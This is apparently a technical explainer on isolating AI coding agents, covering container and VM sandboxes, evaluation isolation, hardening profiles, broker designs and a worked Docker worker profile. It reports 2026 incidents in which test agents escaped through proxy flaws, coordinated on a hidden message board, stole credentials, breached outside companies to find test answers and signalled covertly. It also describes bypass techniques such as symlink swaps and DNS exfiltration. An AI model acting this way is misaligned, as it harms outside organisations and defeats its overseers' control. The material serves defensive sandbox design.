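A coding agent running inside a container may have only one layer of protection, though many developers assume it has two. The agent's own sandbox needs kernel features that the container may withhold, and NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents then run commands without it and don't tell the user. Process sandboxes also leave environment variables readable, so a key stored in one is exposed even when the sandbox is running.

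If a container can't support Codex's sandbox, OpenAI recommends configuring the container to provide the isolation and switching the sandbox off. It recommends this only for trusted projects and warns that a malicious one could send out anything in the container, including Codex's login. Anyone who expects both the container and the sandbox to provide isolation should test each, for example by trying to write a file that only the sandbox should protect.

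### Why Cowork's agent loop left its virtual machine

Claude Cowork is for office work, and its typical user can't judge whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's approval, a full virtual machine on the user's computer. Code inside the virtual machine can access only two folders on the host, the one the user selected and Claude's settings folder. The user can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete.

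The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. This had a security advantage because no process outside the virtual machine could exempt a command from the sandbox. In Claude Code, an outside process decides whether each command has to run in the sandbox, and an injected instruction or a tired user may get that process to make an exception.

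It also meant that if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent didn't start either and couldn't tell the user what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now answer when the virtual machine fails and help find the cause.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network available to the agent's code. That argument is convincing for the code but doesn't cover the loop, which handles text from untrusted files and websites and now runs on the user's own computer. A flaw in the loop's software could do more damage there than inside the virtual machine.

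Local MCP servers moved to the host as well. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the machine tended to break them, and some needed to reach databases or other programs on the host. Cowork now treats them like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. Because these servers run outside the virtual machine, it does little to limit what they can do.

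A virtual machine also prevents the security software that companies install on employees' computers from inspecting what the agent does, because the whole virtual machine appears as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Evaluation environments and Inspect

Evaluators often must let a model attempt things that an ordinary product would try to prevent, such as breaking into a server. They also run many attempts unattended. The test environment has to be realistic enough to measure the skill and closed enough that the model can't use that skill on anyone outside it.

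The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In May 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running such tests. AISI's *Sandboxing* describes how the main evaluation process handles the model's tool calls, while the commands those calls launch run in a separate sandbox. Cowork later adopted a similar division. Each test item can have its own files, and a cybersecurity test can include several machines on a private network.

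In August 2025 AISI added a sandboxing toolkit. It treats isolation as three separate choices, as AISI explains:

- Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code.
- Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox or compromising it.
- Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can contact, including the internet.

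A test of factual knowledge may need no tools, which makes host isolation and network access almost irrelevant. A programming test needs strong host isolation but can often run without a network. A test of online research needs the internet but may not need to run code. Considering tools, host isolation and network access separately makes it harder to overlook one, for example by putting an agent in a strong virtual machine and forgetting that it still has an open network connection.

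The protocol allows different sandbox technologies. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists sandboxes based on Kubernetes, Amazon's virtual machines, the cloud service Modal, and Podman, a container program similar to Docker. Readers therefore can't tell how strongly an evaluation was isolated just from knowing that it used Inspect.

AISI has also examined what an agent can learn without escaping its sandbox. It ran OpenClaw with no outside network access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked the agent to explore its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, worked out the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of its research. AISI found that its name had leaked through network settings and security certificates that the agent could read.

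Nothing left the sandbox in this exercise. But details of the surrounding systems could help an agent plan an escape, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently. Evaluators should therefore remove names and internal addresses from the environment as well as limiting its connections.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models being tested had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The companies gave different explanations, though news reports tended to treat the two disclosures as one story about escaping AI.

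Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. An agent told to attack a practice target can harm an outside organisation without breaking through any barrier if it has a working internet connection.

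In August, AISI reported that during its own tests, agents built on the two companies' models had created fake online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies.

In OpenAI's case, agents worked around their restrictions. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, dates the start to about April, when agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet. Their only permitted connection was a proxy for downloading software packages. By late May they had got out through previously unknown flaws in that proxy, which they also turned into a message board for dividing up work.

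In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and used stolen credentials to search its internal messages for information about their own test. Nobody had asked them to attack the company. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Green writes that the agents expected to find the answers to a cybersecurity test at Hugging Face, while METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

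OpenAI's response made the damage worse. According to Green, an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, after the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. It rebuilt the server but didn't install a fix for a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters and were reading cloud credentials.

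In September, OpenAI caught an agent using name lookups to reach an outside chatbot and paused further training runs of its latest internal model. By then, both companies had consulted outside security firms about the summer's incidents. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that the companies' explanations were plausible but that the public couldn't fully verify them. He understood why a laboratory might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, although publication would let more people look for flaws.

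### Would better configuration have been enough?

The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, thinks the talk of escape is a distraction. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, he argues that many sandboxes lack ordinary protections such as access controls and separated privileges, and that the Hugging Face incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but much of the evidence supports it. If OpenAI had acted on the warning in May, the agents would have lost weeks of preparation. Installing the kernel fix would have made their later progress harder. If the proxy had offered a fixed collection of packages and had no internet connection itself, breaking into it would not have led directly to the internet.

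Green criticizes OpenAI's mistakes, but his account gives reasons to doubt that configuration alone could solve the problem. The agents got out through flaws that weren't publicly known, in the one service they had permission to use, so OpenAI had no fix to install. Green also suspects that the known incidents are only a small part of what happened, because outside investigators keep finding more traces of agent activity on public websites.

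The September incident can support either view. An expert could call it another configuration mistake, because name lookups are a well-known way out of a restricted network and Docker had to close the same gap in its own product in June. But the incident happened at a company with a large security budget, two months after an attack had made containment an urgent concern. If sandboxing works only when nobody makes this kind of mistake, operators should expect it to fail sometimes.

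Better configuration would plausibly have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though nobody can test this now, but it is much harder to accept that it would reliably contain agents of this ability. An operator who has to run such agents should treat every permitted service as part of the boundary, keep valuable credentials out of reach of both the agent and those services, and give someone the authority to stop the run at the first unexplained connection.

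## How a hardening profile differs from a new sandbox design

An operator who wants a stronger sandbox can choose better settings for existing mechanisms or adopt a system that works differently. The two need different evidence. A reader evaluating stricter Landlock settings can rely on what people already know about Landlock and only has to check the settings. When a project publishes a new broker that decides on every file access, nobody outside the project has tested it yet.

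### Published hardening profiles

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* are an example of a reference hardening profile. A developer describes a pod (a group of containers) in a file with named fields. The standards list the values each field may have at each of three levels. Privileged has no restrictions and is for trusted system software. Baseline blocks known ways of gaining extra rights but still allows a pod with default settings. Restricted adds further rules to Baseline, and some software will stop working under them.

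| Field | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| `hostNetwork`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC` (use the machine's own namespaces) | Unset or `false` | Unset or `false` |
| `hostPath` (share a folder from the machine) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| `capabilities` | May add only 13 listed ones | Must drop `ALL`; may add back only `NET_BIND_SERVICE` |
| `seccompProfile.type` | Unset, `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` | `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` |
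| `allowPrivilegeEscalation` | No rule | `false` |
| `runAsNonRoot` | No rule | `true` |

`NET_BIND_SERVICE` lets a program listen on low-numbered ports, as web servers do. `RuntimeDefault` selects the container software's default seccomp filter, and `Localhost` selects a filter the operator has put on the machine. The standards don't restrict what that filter allows, so a pod with a very permissive one still passes.

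Restricted is a sensible starting point for an agent, but it isn't enough. None of the levels limits memory or outgoing connections, and Restricted allows `secret` volumes, which supply passwords and keys to a pod. An agent could therefore read a key and send it to an outside server without breaking any rule. Kubernetes doesn't recommend a single profile for all sandboxed workloads, because the right settings depend on the sandbox. A pod with its own kernel, for example, can safely have rights that would be dangerous in an ordinary container.

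The Kubernetes project maintains the standards, and its group SIG Auth may reconsider whether to add more levels. The rules change between versions; for example, version 1.34 added a rule on health checks directed at other machines. A claim to comply with Restricted therefore needs to include a version number.

A component built into Kubernetes compares each new pod with the chosen level and can block pods that don't comply. Giant Swarm's *Security policy enforcement* describes enforcing the same standards with a different program, Kyverno, so the profile doesn't depend on one enforcer. An operator can also do a trial run to list the existing pods that would break the rules. In the sample output from Kubernetes, the pods that violate Restricted include the cluster's own name server and its database, so applying the level everywhere would cause problems. These checks only read the pod's description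 and don't test whether a forbidden action fails.

The Center for Internet Security publishes a comparable checklist for Docker, the CIS Docker Benchmark. Twistlock's *Executing on NIST SP 800-190* (2018) listed it among the few good resources on container security at the time.

SP 800-190, the publication in Twistlock's title, is broader. *Application container security guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017) was written for the US standards agency NIST, and a NIST bulletin (2017) presents it as practical recommendations for planning, implementing and maintaining containers. According to TechBeacon, it recommends mounting sensitive file systems read-only and keeping no unique, lasting data on the host. NIST also published a companion report, *Security Assurance for Linux Containers*. A tester can check in a second whether `runAsNonRoot` is `true`, but needs judgement to decide whether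 a company has followed advice about maintaining its hosts. SP 800-190 is therefore better understood as guidance from which someone can write a profile. Twistlock, which sold container security software, advertised that its product implemented most of the guide's countermeasures, a claim that buyers would have found hard to verify.

A profile can specify software versions as well as settings. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* includes a machine-readable file with exact versions of bubblewrap and socat, a program that relays connections. The project waits seven days before adopting a release. It leaves Claude Code unpinned so that users always get the latest security fixes. That's reasonable, but each Claude Code release may then create a combination of versions that nobody has tested.

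### Permission for an object instead of a name

*Names Are Not Objects* attributes many published attacks on coding agents to one kind of mistake, in which a program approves a name, such as a path or a command, and a later step connects that name to a different object. For example, six coding assistants wrote to a project file that was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home folder, and their permission prompts showed only the link's name. Another agent allowed `git show`, which normally displays information. With the `--output` option, the command overwrote Git's configuration, and the next `git diff` ran the attacker's program.

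The paper's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the agent in a "cell", a Seatbelt sandbox. The agent can load its own software, but it needs the broker to open workspace files, use the network or start programs. Suppose the agent asks to read `cert.txt`, which is a symbolic link to `.env`, a file of passwords:

1. The broker checks the request's signature, so one agent can't pose as another.
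2. It follows the link to `.env` and notes the file's inode number, which identifies the file whatever its name.
3. It applies its rules to `.env` and finds that reading this file needs approval.
4. It shows the reviewer a request to read `.env`. Any approval covers only this request and this file, expires after ten minutes and works once.
5. When the agent returns with the approval, the broker resolves the name again. It then opens the path one folder at a time, refuses any link on the way and checks the inode number before reading.

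The broker writes a signed log entry before and after it acts. If the agent asks to run Python, the broker starts it in a second Seatbelt sandbox generated from the same rules. Python can use most of the workspace, but it has no network access and can't start other programs.

ZTAC assumes that the attacker controls the model, the agent's runtime and all code in the cell, and may have planted files in the workspace beforehand. This assumption is stricter than that of *Sandlock*, which trusts the runtime. ZTAC still relies on the kernel, Seatbelt, the broker, the person who writes the rules and the reviewer. Its threat model excludes kernel exploits and an agent that encodes a secret it is allowed to read and sends it to a permitted site.

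The evaluation ran 74 scripted attacks on a Mac and checked their actual effects, such as whether a decoy secret reached a server. All 74 succeeded when the agent had direct access to its tools, and 66 against a list of permitted tools. Adding a command sandbox modelled on current products reduced this to 56. Two succeeded against ZTAC, and the broker held another 14 for a reviewer. Both successful attacks sent a key to a permitted site, one encoded and the other split in two. Without the cell, 12 attacks succeeded, because the agent could go around the broker.

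The comparison between 56 and 2 probably exaggerates the benefit of binding permission to objects. The command sandbox let programs read any file on the machine and had no rules for sensitive files in the workspace, so better settings would have stopped some of the 56. The paper also tested removing one defence at a time. Without the approval requirement, 18 more attacks succeeded. Five more succeeded when the broker applied its rules to the requested name instead of the resolved file, and two more when approvals were no longer tied to the object. These groups overlap, but most of the protection seems to come from requiring approval for sensitive actions and leaving the agent no way around the broker. Object binding stops a smaller set of attacks that those measures miss.

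ZTAC's own flaws are perhaps better evidence that the problem is real. While building the attacks and reviewing the code, the project found eight flaws, seven of them name-and-object mistakes of the kind ZTAC was supposed to prevent. In one, a reviewer approved reading a test certificate through a link, and the agent pointed the link at `.env` before using the approval. The project fixed all eight, but others may remain.

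Each request to the broker takes about 4 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record to disk to stop an attacker from replaying old requests. Running a short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. The delay would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply.

Compatibility is a bigger problem. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven full workflows. It failed to create a virtual environment (a separate Python set-up for one project), run a build that starts other programs, or run `git commit -a`. Build tools routinely start other programs, so the prototype isn't ready for general coding work.

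The tests of ZTAC used one small Python project and no real agent, and ZTAC's developers also wrote the attacks. ZTAC has no Linux version yet, partly because Landlock can't exclude a file inside a folder that it allows. ZTAC protects files that other tools will run later, but only if a rule lists them. If the agent edits a test that the developer runs the next day, no rule can determine whether the edit is safe.

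### A supervisor in its own confidential virtual machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different weakness. The supervisor that checks an agent's requests often runs on the same kernel as the agent, or on a host the agent might reach by escaping. An agent that takes over that kernel or host can change the supervisor's rules and logs.

Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in two confidential virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware (the low-level software supplied with it) prevent the host from reading the guest's memory, which it can do in an ordinary one. Airlock adapts NVIDIA's OpenShell to Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture.

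The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. The firmware stops it from sharing memory with the host and leaves it one region shared with the supervisor's machine. All file and network requests go through that region. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination, opens the real connection and replaces a placeholder credential with the real one. When the agent opens a file, a program in the supervisor's machine checks the request and returns the contents. Unlike a Firecracker host, this program can apply rules about paths. An attacker who takes over the agent's kernel still has to send every request through these checks.

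The supervisor's machine also copies its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, an outside service that accepts only additions. Each new HTTPS connection waits until the service has stored a record of it, so an attacker who later takes over the supervisor can't erase that record. Four of the eight authors work for Microsoft, which runs the ledger.

Airlock is designed for an attacker who controls everything in the agent's machine and may also control the host's operating system. Its security depends on the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a full Linux kernel. By the paper's line counts, the prototype adds more than 9,000 lines of code to these trusted parts.

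The supervisor also has to handle data from a hostile agent correctly. A flaw there like those in OpenAI's package proxy could let the agent bypass Airlock's file and network rules. Entries already in the ledger would survive and help investigators.

No commercial processor with Arm's feature was available, so the project tested the functions in an emulator and measured speed on a small development board that imitates the feature in software. Across 12 agent tasks, each run six times per set-up, the average time was 91.4 seconds with Airlock and 85.7 seconds with OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine. Time spent outside the model and remote services was a third higher with Airlock. Copying the log to the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds.

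Some operations slowed down much more. Large transfers between the two machines were 51–70% slower than transfers within one machine, and small writes that a program forced to disk took 2.5 times as long. In ordinary use, most of this slowdown is hard to notice next to the model's response time, but a database that saves every change to disk would be noticeably slower.

Abdollahi and colleagues report no attacks on the prototype. They argue that it is secure by going through shared memory, network access, files, credentials and logs, and explaining which component blocks the attacker at each point. The argument is clear, but it can't rule out mistakes in thousands of lines of new code. They also acknowledge that an agent might still signal to the host through timing or the processor's cache, as OpenAI's agents did in tests. Airlock doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a service that its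 rules allow.

### Four questions that separate settings from designs

Four questions help to distinguish a profile from a new design:

- Does the work change which actions the sandbox checks?
- Does it change which component enforces the decision?
- Does it change what has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold?
- Can it guarantee something that no setting of the existing tools could?

A "yes" to any of them means that at least part of the work is a new design.

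For a stricter list of permitted system calls, the answer to all four questions is no. The same kernel runs the filter at the same points, and the new list only makes it refuse more calls. The list is therefore a hardening profile, though it may still improve security a great deal.

A guarantee counts as new only if the settings already available could not provide it, whatever settings the operator used before. For example, an operator who turns off the network gains a valuable guarantee that nothing will leave through it. But network namespaces could always provide that guarantee, so the operator has only chosen a better setting.

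| | Actions checked | Enforced by | Must work correctly | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter seccomp list | System calls, as before | The kernel, as before | The kernel, as before | The same kind of limit, with less kernel code exposed |
| Known tools, combined without new trusted code | Whatever each tool already checks | Each tool, as before | Each tool that a guarantee relies on | Whatever follows from the tools' own guarantees |
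| *Names Are Not Objects* | The agent's file, program and network requests, even in its own workspace | A new broker, with Seatbelt | Kernel, Seatbelt, broker, rules and reviewer, but not the agent's runtime | An approval covers only the object that the reviewer saw |
| *Airlock* | File and network requests from a whole virtual machine | A supervisor in a separate confidential virtual machine | Processor, firmware and the supervisor's machine, but not the host | The rules still apply after an attacker takes over the agent's kernel and the host |

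### When a combination counts as new

Combinations of known tools are the hardest to classify. For example, Codex by default allows broad read access but blocks the network. This protects against leaks in a way that follows directly from what each mechanism already guarantees, so the combination is a hardening profile.

OpenShell also consists largely of familiar parts, including seccomp, Landlock and containers. As Abdollahi and colleagues describe it, a small broker beside the agent uses seccomp to catch each attempt to use a network socket, and passes the request to a supervisor in a separate container. The supervisor applies the rules, inserts credentials and opens the connection. Seccomp can't recognise a website or insert a credential, so OpenShell relies on the supervisor for both. Because the supervisor is new code, OpenShell is a new design. A published set of tested settings for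 OpenShell would be a profile.

*Sandlock* is similar. According to *Names Are Not Objects*, it leaves decisions that depend on runtime conditions to a supervisor, which, unlike a fixed seccomp filter, can inspect a new program's arguments without giving the agent a chance to change them after the check.

Every combination of tools needs some new code, if only a script that starts them in the right order. If that script starts the agent before applying the limits, it gives no protection. A launcher like Su and Wen's applies the limits before any untrusted code runs, so the agent has little opportunity to attack it. A supervisor, by contrast, receives requests from hostile code for as long as the agent works. The more decisions the new code makes while the agent is running, the more it needs testing as a new design.

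Apache Magpie's set-up is closer to a profile by this standard. It relies mainly on existing tools and lists the failures it should prevent, including an agent inheriting credentials through environment variables. Unfortunately, profiles often lack such a list, which testers can use to decide what to try.

Known parts can also interfere with one another, as Codex's sandbox and a container sometimes do, so a combination needs testing as a whole even if it requires no new code.

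### What evidence each claim needs

The publisher of a profile should provide conformance tests and compatibility results. A conformance test checks that the settings are active on the running system and that a forbidden action fails. For a rule against reading credentials, this means trying to read a dummy credentials file from inside the sandbox, including from a child process. Compatibility results show which ordinary tasks still work. The publisher should also state the versions tested and the known gaps, but doesn't have to demonstrate again that Landlock or Firecracker is sound.

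A new design needs all of this, plus a security argument, an adversarial evaluation and measured overhead. The security argument should explain how the guarantee follows from the listed assumptions. In the adversarial evaluation, people try to break the system, preferably people who didn't build it.

*Names Are Not Objects* provides every kind of evidence, but from a small prototype and with attacks from its own project. *Airlock* provides a detailed argument and careful measurements, but still needs adversarial testing. It ran realistic tasks without checking whether the agent's answers were correct.

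Researchers should also test a new design against the same attacks as a carefully configured set of existing tools. Without that comparison, which neither paper makes, an operator can't tell whether a new system is worth adopting or whether a few stricter rules would be enough.

A product description that mentions only Landlock and seccomp encourages buyers to trust the product as much as they trust those mechanisms, even though most of the risk may be in a new supervisor.

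### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* offers a common way to describe both profiles and designs. TechRadar dates its publication to March 2026, in the article by the chief executive of Coder, a vendor of development environments. The taxonomy's own page marks version 1.0 as awaiting community review.

The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength:

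- 0: nothing enforces a limit.
- 1: the agent's code can ignore the limit, as with a proxy set only through environment variables.
- 2: separate software enforces the limit. The agent can't get around it from inside, but an operator can change it.
- 3: the operating system's kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4: the protected thing isn't there at all. For example, the sandbox has no network device, or the real key never enters it.

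A second score, from 0 to 3, describes how detailed the control is. The service E2B, for example, gets 4.1 for compute isolation because it uses Firecracker with an on-or-off boundary, but only 1.1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in environment variables.

The scores are less reliable than their precision suggests. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a copy of the project's full scoring text, calls scores preliminary if they are based only on documentation and source code, and TechRadar reports that nearly all published scores were inferred from documentation. The rules are also open to interpretation. The scoring text caps any control with an "escape hatch" at 1, but Claude Code gets 3 for compute isolation even though it can run exempted commands outside its sandbox.

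georgebuilds suggests combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. This is useful for finding a product that fills a gap, but it assumes that the products work together as well as they do alone, which is exactly what a combination has to prove.

High scores don't rule out a leak either. According to TechRadar, data theft counts as addressed under the taxonomy if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Claude Cowork would apparently have met that condition at the time of the upload attack, because strength measures how hard a limit is to bypass and that attack didn't bypass any. Coder's chief executive also points out that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and that the logging score doesn't reflect how quickly a person learns about a problem. He tried to score OpenAI's test environment, but the company hadn't published enough information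 for most of the layers.

The scale also can't show whether a design is new. Turning off the network can raise a score from 0 to 4 with one setting. Firecracker and a confidential virtual machine both score 4 for compute isolation, so the score doesn't show what Airlock changes. The seven layers are more useful as a checklist for someone writing a profile.

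## A restricted-worker profile, setting by setting

A checklist of layers becomes a profile once someone picks a value for every setting, works out what that value will break, and writes a test for it. Most of the values for a restricted worker have precedents. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a hardened Docker command with a reason for most of its options. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes a complete runner, the program that starts sandboxed jobs and collects their results.

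### A published runner

On Jiang and colleagues' platform, a model writes short Python scripts that call paid services, for example to generate one image for each shot of a brand video. The paper is mainly about repairing scripts that fail halfway, without paying again for the calls that succeeded. This repair method only works if a script has no other route to the services, so the paper also specifies the sandbox.

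The runner starts each script in a Docker container from a fixed image. The container has no network, no Linux capabilities and a read-only root file system. The script runs as an ordinary user with `no_new_privs` set, under a seccomp filter and limits on processor time, memory and processes. The container's workspaces are in memory and disappear with it. Before the script starts, the controller checks the resource controls, the isolation profile and the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents.

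The script requests a service by exchanging files with a broker outside the container. The broker checks whether this job may use the service and then makes the call. The provider's credentials stay on the host. The runner limits the size of the source, the inputs and the output.

An acceptance script runs sixteen checks on this setup. The paper names eleven of them: network isolation, read-only files, non-root execution, seccomp, authorization of requests to the broker, output limits, timeout, export of results, "budget downgrade", concurrency, and an audit of the services used. Only the first four concern isolation from the machine. Most of the others concern the channel to the broker and the job's limits, which makes sense because a runner has the most new code there. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the individual checks or report their results, and most of their experiments ran without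 Docker, so the list is more useful as a template than as evidence that the sandbox works.

The platform also checks each script before it runs and rejects imports, loops without a fixed bound, and parallel calls without a guard. When the project tested the checker on deliberately damaged scripts, it missed parallel calls that went through a list variable. The project fixed that gap, and the container guards against anything else the checker misses. `pytest` and nearly every Python project depend on imports, so a coding worker can't use this kind of checker and has to rely on the container alone.

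### The date-parser task and its configuration

Suppose a small Python project has a date parser with 40 tests, of which 1 fails because the parser rejects 29 February 2028. The operator gives the worker 2 processor cores, 4 GiB of memory, at most 128 processes and 20 minutes. The controller keeps the loop that talks to the model and runs the model's commands in this container:

```
docker run --detach --init --name job-417 \
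  --network none \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /work:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=1g,uid=10001,gid=10001,mode=0700 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=256m \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/417/input,dst=/input,readonly \
  --env HOME=/work \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --security-opt seccomp=builtin \
  --cpus 2 --memory 4g --memory-swap 4g --pids-limit 128 \
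  --log-driver none \
  registry.example/python-worker@sha256:DIGEST \
  sleep infinity
```

`DIGEST` stands for the recorded fingerprint of the image, which already contains Python, `pytest` and the project's dependencies. The container only waits for the controller to send it commands with `docker exec`, and these run under the container's limits. Docker has no setting for a container's total running time, so the controller has to time the job and call `docker kill job-417` after 20 minutes.

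The command resembles Anthropic's, with a few changes. Anthropic's example mounts the code read-only, which suits an agent that only analyses it. A worker repairing code has to change files, so here it edits a copy in `/work`. `--memory-swap 4g` stops the container from using disk space as extra memory, which Docker otherwise allows if the host has swap space. `--log-driver none` stops code in the container from filling the host's disk with log messages.

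The controller creates `/jobs/417/input` by exporting only the files recorded in version control. This leaves out an untracked `.env` file, but a password committed in one of the exported files is still included. Anthropic's list of files to leave out also includes private keys and the tokens that package managers store.

This exact combination of settings is an illustration and has no test record. An operator would have to run the tests in the table's last column on the real system.

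| Setting | Harm it limits | Work it may break | Test that it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controller | Code in the worker changes the rules or reads the controller's secrets | Projects that start containers of their own | Docker's control socket and the controller's processes don't appear in the worker |
| Non-root user | Code changes files that belong to root, or starts an escape attempt with root's rights | Installing system packages | `id -u` prints 10001 |
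| Pinned image | Someone replaces the worker's software without review | Automatic security updates | The running image matches the recorded digest |
| Read-only root | Code alters `pytest` or Python for later commands | Programs that write to their own folder or the usual home folder | Creating a file in `/home/worker` fails with "Read-only file system" |
| Temporary workspace | Files planted during one task affect the next | Long tasks that must survive a crash | A marker file doesn't appear in the next container |
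| No network | Code leaks data or attacks other machines | Installing packages; tests that use live services | Connections by name and by number fail, and only the loopback interface exists |
| No standing credentials | Code steals a key and uses it elsewhere | Private packages, `git push` | A decoy token in the controller's environment and home folder doesn't appear in the worker |
| Dropped capabilities | Code that gains root's identity also gains root's special rights | Mounting file systems, capturing network traffic | The `CapBnd` line of `/proc/self/status` is all zeros |
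| `no_new_privs` | A setuid program gives code its owner's rights | `sudo` and `su` | The `NoNewPrivs` line reads 1, and a setuid test program still runs as user 10001 |
| Seccomp filter | Code reaches rarely used, possibly flawed parts of the kernel | Sandboxes inside the sandbox, including those of some browsers | The `Seccomp` line reads 2, and creating a user namespace fails |
| Resource limits | A runaway process slows or crashes the machine | Large builds, programs with many threads | An attempt to start 200 processes fails before 128; the kernel kills a program that takes 5 GiB |
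| Bounded return channel | Code floods the controller or slips in extra files | Large or binary results | The controller refuses a result one byte over the limit |

Some of these settings can hide the fact that another is missing. An ordinary user can't write to `/usr/local/bin` anyway, so a write there fails even if somebody forgot `--read-only`. The test in the table therefore uses `/home/worker`, which the worker's user owns in the image. Capabilities have the same problem. A non-root process normally has no active capabilities, whatever Docker's settings, so `CapEff` shows zeros whether or not Docker dropped them. `CapBnd` shows the difference because it lists the capabilities that the process could still acquire.

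A failed action is evidence about a setting only if the action would have succeeded without it. The simplest way to check is to run each test once with its setting removed, on a machine where this does no harm. This check is especially important for the user namespace test, because some hosts forbid ordinary users to create user namespaces even without a seccomp filter.

The kernel counts files in `/work` and `/tmp` toward the 4 GiB memory limit, so a program that fills its workspace has less memory left. It also counts every thread toward the 128-process limit, which numerical libraries can reach if they start one thread per host core. `noexec` stops programs in the workspace from running directly and prevents Python from loading compiled extensions there. A date parser in plain Python doesn't need to do either, but a project that compiles C code would. `noexec` does little to stop an attacker,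 since `python script.py` still works.

The profile still relies on the host's kernel. An operator who expects hostile code can run the same image under gVisor by adding `--runtime=runsc` and repeating the tests. Anthropic warns that work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower under gVisor, but the slowdown would hardly matter with 40 small tests.

### A normal run and a denied connection

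The controller starts the container, runs the tests from the table and discards that container. It then starts a fresh one and copies the project from `/input` to `/work/src`. It sends the model the request and a description of a single tool, which runs commands in the container.

The model issues a `pytest` command. The controller runs it and returns the output, cut off at a fixed length, which shows that 39 tests passed and 1 failed. The model then reads the parser, finds a table that lists February as having 28 days in every year, and edits it. All 40 tests pass on the next run.

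To collect the result, the controller runs this command:

```
docker exec job-417 diff -ruN -x __pycache__ -x .pytest_cache \
  /input /work/src | head -c 65537
```

The controller compares the original with the edited copy and reads at most 65,537 bytes of the resulting patch. If it reads all 65,537, the patch is over the 64 KiB limit and the controller rejects it. Otherwise, the controller saves the patch as untrusted text and removes the container.

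Running `diff` inside the container prevents the worker from using a symbolic link to expose host files. If the worker put its result in a folder shared with the host, it could make `result.patch` a symbolic link to `/home/dev/.aws/credentials`, and a controller that didn't check for links would read the host's credentials. Inside the container, a link leads only to files that the worker could read anyway.

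Some tasks need to return more than a patch. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, covers agents that need to make changes on GitHub, such as posting a comment or proposing a code change. The agent has read-only access and submits a structured request for each operation, which a separate process with write permission carries out.

Now suppose the model tries to use `python-dateutil` in the parser. The library isn't in the image, so the model requests `pip install python-dateutil`. `pip` tries to look up `pypi.org`, but the lookup fails because the container's network namespace has no route to a name server. After several retries, `pip` exits with an error that it found no matching version of the package. The controller returns this error to the model, which has to fix the existing code instead.

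The message is misleading because the package exists. A model that takes it literally may try other package names or versions, so the controller's instructions should mention that the worker is offline.

If a malicious test tries to connect directly to a numeric address, the kernel returns "Network is unreachable" and no data leaves. The test can hide this error from its output, and an empty network namespace doesn't log attempts as a proxy would. An operator who wants to know about attempted leaks has to record them separately, for example by tracing system calls.

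### Tests in both directions

*Permission Denied*, from the company Accomplish AI, applied similar restrictions to twelve coding agents and measured the effect on their work. Before each run, the test software runs three kinds of probe. Direct probes try a forbidden operation, such as contacting a blocked domain. Adversarial probes try to bypass the restriction through a nested shell, a child process, a numeric address or an unusual port. Enablement probes confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the software discards the sandbox and starts a new one, and the failure doesn't count against the agent.

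The enablement probes are necessary because a broken sandbox passes every test that checks whether forbidden actions are blocked. If the proxy has crashed, the agent can't reach any site, forbidden or permitted. It would then fail its tasks, and researchers would blame the security policy or the model.

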